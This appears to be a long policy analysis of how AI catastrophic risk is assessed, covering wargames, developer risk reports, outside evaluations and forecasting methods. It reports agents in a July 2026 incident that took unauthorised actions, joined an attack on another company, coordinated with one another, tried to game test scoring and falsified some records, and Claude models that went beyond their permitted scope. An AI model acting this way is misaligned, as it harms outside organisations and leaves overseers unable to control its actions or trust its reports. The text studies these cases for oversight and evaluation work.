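RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or whose national security work AGI might affect. It then added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees or its own AI experts. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably brings in few officials who regard the subject as a distraction, some of whom would be involved in a real crisis.

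Players also do only light role-play, representing the interests of their post without having to imitate anyone who has held it. This lets them think aloud, but it removes much of what shapes real advice, such as loyalty to a president, rivalry between departments and fear of blame. The players in Cyber Surprise could recommend sabotage knowing that nobody would retaliate. Real officials might be more cautious, or more reckless out of fear.

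RAND asks players what capabilities and plans they would want without requiring trade-offs, which encourages long lists. Smith and colleagues report seven main capabilities and five playbooks from Robot Insurgency. The players treated some as priorities but, unlike teams in Intelligence Rising, never had to give up one to get another.

None of the published exercises has a control group. RAND adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable in exploratory work but makes the four runs harder to compare. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or may receive draft playbooks to criticise. RAND could test whether quick attribution makes players less likely to recommend confronting China by giving it only to randomly chosen groups. To learn whether the players' advice would stop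 the agents, RAND would also need a credible way to decide what would happen next.

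## Official and laboratory assessments of current systems

RAND's story Robot Insurgency assumes that its AI agents can spread around the world and seize factories. Governments and AI companies also assess existing systems by testing what a model can do and what it tends to do, then judging whether the combination is enough for severe harm. Both matter because a model might be able to copy itself to outside computers but never try, or might try often and always fail.

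The final judgement also depends on how people will use the model and whether its safeguards will work. Two assessors can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about the risk.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to an official international view. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, so the report doesn't commit any government to its conclusions.

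According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, humans could lose control of AI systems if the systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report's experts concluded that current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

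Experts disagree widely about how likely later systems are to become capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing may not settle the question.

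The experts think AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Their finding that current systems fall short could therefore hold for years or become outdated within months.

### RAND's comparison with asteroids and volcanoes

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess dangers to civilisation as a whole. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six of them: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and rapid and severe climate change.

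RAND treated the risk from AI as deeply uncertain and likely to change, because there is no past record from which to estimate it and it depends on what companies and governments decide to build and how they use it. AI could also make some of the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. By contrast, scientists can use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions happen, and those rates barely change from one decade to the next.

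Officials can compare the cost of a telescope that finds asteroids with a known rate of impacts, but they have to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. That likelihood also partly depends on their own decisions.

### How Anthropic reached its "low" rating

AI companies assess their own models in more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, covers the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

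Anthropic found Opus 5.5 about as good at AI research as its earlier model Claude Mythos 5.1, or slightly better, but far from able to replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. Anthropic also found no sign that the model could develop new kinds of offensive cyber capability.

To assess behaviour, Anthropic relied heavily on an automated audit of simulated situations, of which there were roughly 2,000 according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or go beyond its permitted limits. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and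 situations based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the audit still has limitations.

One limit is statistical. Suppose a model behaved well in all 2,000 situations. If it misbehaved in 0.15% of cases on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − 0.0015)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

Over a million tasks, that rate would mean about 1,500 cases of misbehaviour. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

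The audit alone therefore can't establish that the risk is low. Anthropic carried the rating over from its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which supports the rating with eight claims. The table shows four of these claims beside limitations that Anthropic lists in the same report.

| Possibility | Anthropic's judgement | Acknowledged limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely | These abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes |
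| A model has severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Unnoticed misalignment appears only in certain situations | Low expected harm | It may be harder to find and more harmful than expected |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe if misalignment is general and unnoticed | Somewhat likely | Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow |

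The low rating depends heavily on the second row. Anthropic claims only that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have general misalignment that nobody had noticed, so the rating is justified only if such misalignment is rare.

Anthropic gives four reasons to think its models are unlikely to have hidden goals: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges such goals "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining moderate reasons into a strong one is sound if they are largely independent. But if the tests miss a well-hidden goal, they may have missed one in earlier models too, and the reasons based on test results and on earlier models would fail together.

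Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Model 2 is an unreleased internal system that appears to be more powerful than the best Mythos model.

The "low" rating covers only misalignment. The Risk Report treats automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons separately, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that these three subjects don't cover every way the model could contribute to a disaster. A well-aligned model could also be easier to misuse. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic normally applies, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

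### What outsiders checked

Two external evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic says their results on AI research agreed with its own conclusion.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the argument behind the misalignment rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic described but couldn't check that evidence. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarises METR's position as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

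METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, is a newer and deeper check. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

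The measurements behind that judgement allow some room for disagreement. METR found that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes these findings. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

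If AI caused 60% of the increase in the pace of progress, and progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its old level, which is less than a doubling. If progress is three times as fast, the same share would have raised it to 2.2 times. Anthropic and METR could therefore look at similar data and reach different conclusions about whether AI had doubled the pace.

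The disagreement matters for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up before anyone loses control. thezvi thinks the measured acceleration is several months ahead of that scenario, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could slow progress. Readers can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

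### The July incident as a test of the scenarios

Accidents can show how a model behaves in situations its testers didn't think of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

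OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. About 1,200 of them nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident supports some of the assumptions that scenario writers make, but not others:

| Assumption | Evidence from July |
|---|---|
| AI systems will take actions nobody authorised | Strong: about 700 agents joined the attack, although it was outside their task |
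| Separate AI agents will cooperate | Strong: they shared discoveries, divided up work and gave one another assignments |
| AI systems will hide what they have done | Some: METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated |
| AI systems will keep control once they gain it | None: activity died down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July |
| AI systems will aim to disempower people | None: their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored |

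The agents swapped tips, and some also took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. This cooperation makes it more reasonable for the AI Futures Project's exercises to treat many AI agents as a few organised groups.

But the agents already had a reason to work together, because many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents with conflicting aims might cooperate much less. One agent, quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined, though many may not have known that they could.

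The incident also gives limited support to the argument about instrumental goals. Agents pursuing only a good test score attacked another company to get information, which shows that a modest goal can lead to harmful actions. The next steps in Carlsmith's argument require much more than this. The power-seeking must cause over a trillion dollars of damage and then grow until people can't reverse it. The July attack probably ranks no higher than a deviation on Apollo Research's scale.

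AI agents' goals are easy to misread at first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI initially reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but outside researchers who read the records concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. A scenario based on the first account would have given the agents a slightly different goal.

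METR had a limited view of the incident. Its researchers used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Some of the attackers' communication was missing from the data. The researchers also did not examine earlier incidents in training or a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so they can't rule out more worrying behaviour in those cases.

METR reached a similar conclusion about lasting control in an earlier assessment, which covered internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. The assessment excluded AI that weakens human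 control indirectly, so it is not evidence against gradual disempowerment.

### Incidents involving Anthropic's models

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models have taken unsanctioned actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. The cases are therefore only weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real target.

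In a different test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That percentage applies to one kind of cybersecurity challenge with the usual cyber safeguards turned off, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer, but it shows that the behaviour happened more than once.

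### How far to trust a developer's own assessment

After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No outside organisation could have carried out this search without the company's help, because only the developer can see all the records.

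Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it searched about 141,000 records, because the search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those tests while collecting material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped to uncover the incident.

Developers also have an interest in the answer. A high risk rating could delay a product or alarm investors, and Anthropic has filed papers with the US financial regulator to offer shares to the public, as thezvi notes. Anthropic designs many of its own tests and sets its own thresholds, and it updated the threshold for automated AI research between its previous report and the August Risk Report. The report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly an independent reviewer. The company has itself warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a post reported by Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns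 AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. ("Eval" is short for evaluation.)

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, has raised similar doubts. He resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is mainly worried about harms more ordinary than extinction. His departure doesn't show that any particular test result is wrong, but it is a reason to want someone other than OpenAI to check the results.

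A company's admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances because it has less reason to invent them. Anthropic's disclosure of the incidents and its decision to raise its own risk rating are therefore fairly strong evidence that the problems are real. Its claim that the remaining risk is low needs more outside support, some of which METR provides by agreeing with it.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although the two companies already run a joint business group. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. METR's researchers stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers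 from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggests that the law should require companies to accept an investigation after any sufficiently serious incident. The proposal is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States and publishes its findings without needing the airline's permission. METR could study the July attack only because OpenAI agreed to give it access, and OpenAI could remove confidential information before the findings were published.

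## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, even among people who have studied the question for months. Some critics conclude that nobody can estimate this probability well enough to guide a government. Others reply that a government has to act on some view of the risk anyway, so it should state that view openly.

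### Why extinction is hard to forecast

A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, but someone who forecasts extinction has no past cases to learn from and will never get any.

The danger may also change in response to precautions. Unlike an asteroid, a terrorist who finds one route blocked will look for another, and an AI system might do the same. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual ways of modelling cyberattacks assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. Those methods don't account for AI systems that attack on their own or whose abilities change quickly.

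Forecasts can change the outcome too. If a government hears that a risk is 10% and reduces it to 1%, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect this assumption makes most estimates too high.

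The historical record is also biased, because human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Suppose an experiment had a 10% chance of destroying the Earth each time physicists ran it. Humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 runs, but any survivors would know of 20 safe runs, so their record would be poor evidence that the experiment was safe. Researchers call this effect the "anthropic shadow", a term unrelated to the company Anthropic.

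The shadow doesn't hide accidents that leave survivors, and near misses can help fill gaps in the record. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67% chance that a century of records would contain no such strike, but astronomers could still learn from asteroids that passed close by. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could be similarly useful to people studying AI, except that nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for every catastrophe.

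### The case against using the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on such probabilities. They think a forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

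Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the frequency of past accidents. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count, but that is accurate enough to set a price. For AI, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, upheavals like the industrial revolution, or accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

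A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to much larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

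The remaining method is judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer rather than quantitative models.

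Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent forecasting record is little evidence that someone can estimate very small risks accurately. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates every one-in-a-million risk. An organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

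The objection is weaker for larger errors. By the same formula, an organiser would need roughly 10,000 forecasts under the first rule, or a million under the second, to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. One person couldn't make that many, but a large group could. Even then, it would be unclear whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to forecasting extinction. The tournament's short-run results also gave no reason to prefer either group's long-run estimates.

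Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to suspect underestimates too, but set these aside because they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

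But distrust of high estimates is not evidence that the risk is low. One reader, commenting on the essay, asks whether the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation. Another reader doubts that anyone can define what the risk would be without safety work, because companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them.

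### What a decision implies about the probability

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned NASA of the danger but, like people assessing AI, had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have no alternative to rough, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also defends probabilities as useful for policy. One advantage, according to a forum summary of Hickman's argument, is that people can check who has predicted AI progress accurately.

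A simple decision with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units. A government could restrict AI development, which would cost 10 units and halve the risk. It could also strengthen hospitals and power grids, which would cost one unit, bring three units of other benefits and reduce the AI risk by a tenth. The table shows the expected net benefit of each measure on its own.

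| Measure | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI development | −9.5 | +40 |
| Strengthen hospitals and power grids | +2.1 | +12 |

The government should strengthen hospitals and grids in either case, so it doesn't need to know the risk to make that decision. To decide on restriction, it needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 2%, because halving a 2% risk saves exactly the 10 units that restriction costs. The tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% and its superforecasters gave 0.38%, so the two groups' estimates support opposite decisions on restriction.

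A government that accepts the other figures but declines to restrict AI is therefore acting as if the risk were below 2%. But if restriction reduced the risk by only a tenth, it would not be worth its cost even at a risk of 5%. If restriction increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. An observer can't infer a single probability from the government's decision, because the decision also depends on its values and its beliefs about remedies.

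The risk needed to justify restriction also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss were a million units instead of 1,000, restriction would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.002%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who count every life that might ever exist can justify almost any policy this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks those probabilities have no basis.

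### Ten methods compared

Some methods may still be better than others. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, found that none of the estimates behind claims of a high extinction risk came from a rigorous, suitable method. Beard and colleagues later reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods from "very low" to "high" on four criteria:

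- **Rigour:** how well the method uses the limited evidence.
- **Uncertainty:** how well it measures doubt and counters bias.
- **Accessibility:** how easily a small research group could use it.
- **Utility:** how much it helps people choose policies and explain them.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
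| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy or similar measures | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
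| Trained or structured expert groups | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

In Beard and colleagues' assessment, adapted large-scale models, Bayesian networks and structured expert groups do best, though no single method is best overall. Researchers can adapt a climate model to study extreme warming, but they have no established model of AI takeover.

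The ratings are informal, and a high score for rigour means that a method uses evidence well, not that its answers have proved accurate. Two people using the same method can get very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

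Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion. Beard and colleagues therefore recommended structured methods such as Delphi studies. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar procedure two years later, and its participants barely moved towards agreement. Structured methods can clarify why people disagree without supplying the evidence to resolve the disagreement.

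Seth Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) that the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count as existential. To estimate the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, for example, an analyst must consider how severe the war would be as well as how likely it is. Baum also noted that the methods with the best results tended to be the hardest to use, so better estimates would take a large investment.

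Baum then considered when it is useful to estimate a probability. According to GCRI's summary of the paper, an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often more interested in an analyst's reasoning than in the final figure. Strengthening hospitals, in the example above, comes close to having no downside, but the probability matters when deciding whether to restrict AI.

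In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), the reviewers accepted that rigorous methods tend to be less accessible but thought the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. Their original review suggests how, since few authors who gave a personal estimate had done even the few hours of training that can teach people to judge their own uncertainty, and many didn't set out their reasoning.

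### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some experts have given extremely low estimates of catastrophic risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Few people could be that sure of anything, even that their calculations are correct.

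Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader has to include the possibility that it isn't:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1%:

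(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand

The total is about a hundred times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even if that figure were one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They distinguish three sources of error:

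- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model:** the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

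The safety case for the RHIC, an American particle collider, relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. It overlooked that people could only observe a planet that had survived, an effect known as the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion a year, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

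This reasoning raises very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, and would likewise lower an estimate close to 100%. An estimate in between could move either way. For example, an argument might put the risk at 5% but have a 50% chance of being flawed. The overall estimate would then be about 2.6% if the risk is 0.1% when the argument is flawed, or 12.5% if that risk is 20%.

The result is therefore most useful against confident claims that AI is safe. Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist, who gave each of four layers of protection a 90% chance of working, estimated the risk at 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that the optimist has overlooked something that could defeat all four layers, and a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total rises to about 0.26%, which is 26 times as high but still far below Carlsmith's 5%.

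One objection is that this method would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that with no plausible way for the pencil to cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A more serious objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for error has to guess that chance. Ord and colleagues agree that such chances are very hard to estimate, but even crude estimates can show that a tiny probability is too low.

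Independent arguments can reduce the uncertainty. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis first argued that any tiny black hole would quickly decay. If that was wrong, the black hole could still be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge quickly, which it probably couldn't do. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger. AI companies could use the same methods, but their arguments would have to be independent, unlike a set of tests that would all miss the same well-hidden goal.

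### Planning without probabilities

Planners can also look for policies that don't depend on a probability. They call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works or which values to put into a model of it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for climate policies that hold up across many competing economic models, without giving each model a probability. It finds that these policies involve faster cuts in emissions.

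*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules for choosing such a policy. The max-min rule picks the policy whose worst result is best. The min-max regret rule looks at how much worse each policy does than the best available one in each scenario, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. With invented scores, the two rules can disagree:

| Policy | AI stays an ordinary tool | Serious misuse | Attempted AI takeover | Worst result | Largest regret |
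|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI alone | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Build resilience | 95 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Restrict development | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The max-min rule favours restriction, and the min-max regret rule favours resilience. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes max-min as often too conservative, because it is based only on the worst case.

One objection is that somebody has to choose the columns. Without the takeover scenario, both rules favour resilience. An analyst who leaves it out as too far-fetched has judged its probability, even without writing down a number. Climate researchers face the same choice. One study tested its policies with three values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and three for the resulting damage. Anyone who thought a more extreme value likely would have wanted it included.

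Existential stakes make this problem worse. If a takeover scored −1,000 under the first two policies, both rules would favour restriction, however unlikely the takeover was. An analyst who compared average results across only the takeover and ordinary-tool scenarios would prefer restriction to resilience only if the probability of takeover was above about 4%. Adding a scenario in which the power to restrict AI makes a dictatorship permanent could reverse the choice again.

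Planning of this kind still requires less than forecasting does, because officials who can't agree whether a takeover has a 1% or a 10% chance may agree that it belongs on the list of scenarios to consider. They can also see which policies fail only in scenarios that everyone finds absurd.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Three of their four groups of measures are meant to help whatever happens to AI:

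- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up technical expertise in government, funding research and requiring transparency from developers
- developing early-warning systems and defences against known dangers

The fourth group includes open releases of AI models and greater competition. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, yet recommend pursuing them cautiously for now. This group therefore fails their own test of robustness. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies is fragile too, because one leak or technical breakthrough could defeat it.

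Kapoor and Narayanan developed that defence in 2026, after the writer Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reply that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the risks only briefly. Enforcing restrictions for longer, they argue, would require ever more control over research. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

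Their examples concern people who misuse AI. A few months could matter much more if a developer needed that time to fix a misaligned system, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Resilience would also help less against a system that could defeat the defences.

Avoiding numbers also makes it hard for officials to weigh one policy against another, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Governments could instead prohibit certain dangers outright, as treaties do with chemical and biological weapons, but regulators would still have to judge how close an AI system was to posing a prohibited danger. Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to be ready to change course, but a government would similarly have to decide how much evidence of danger was enough to do so.
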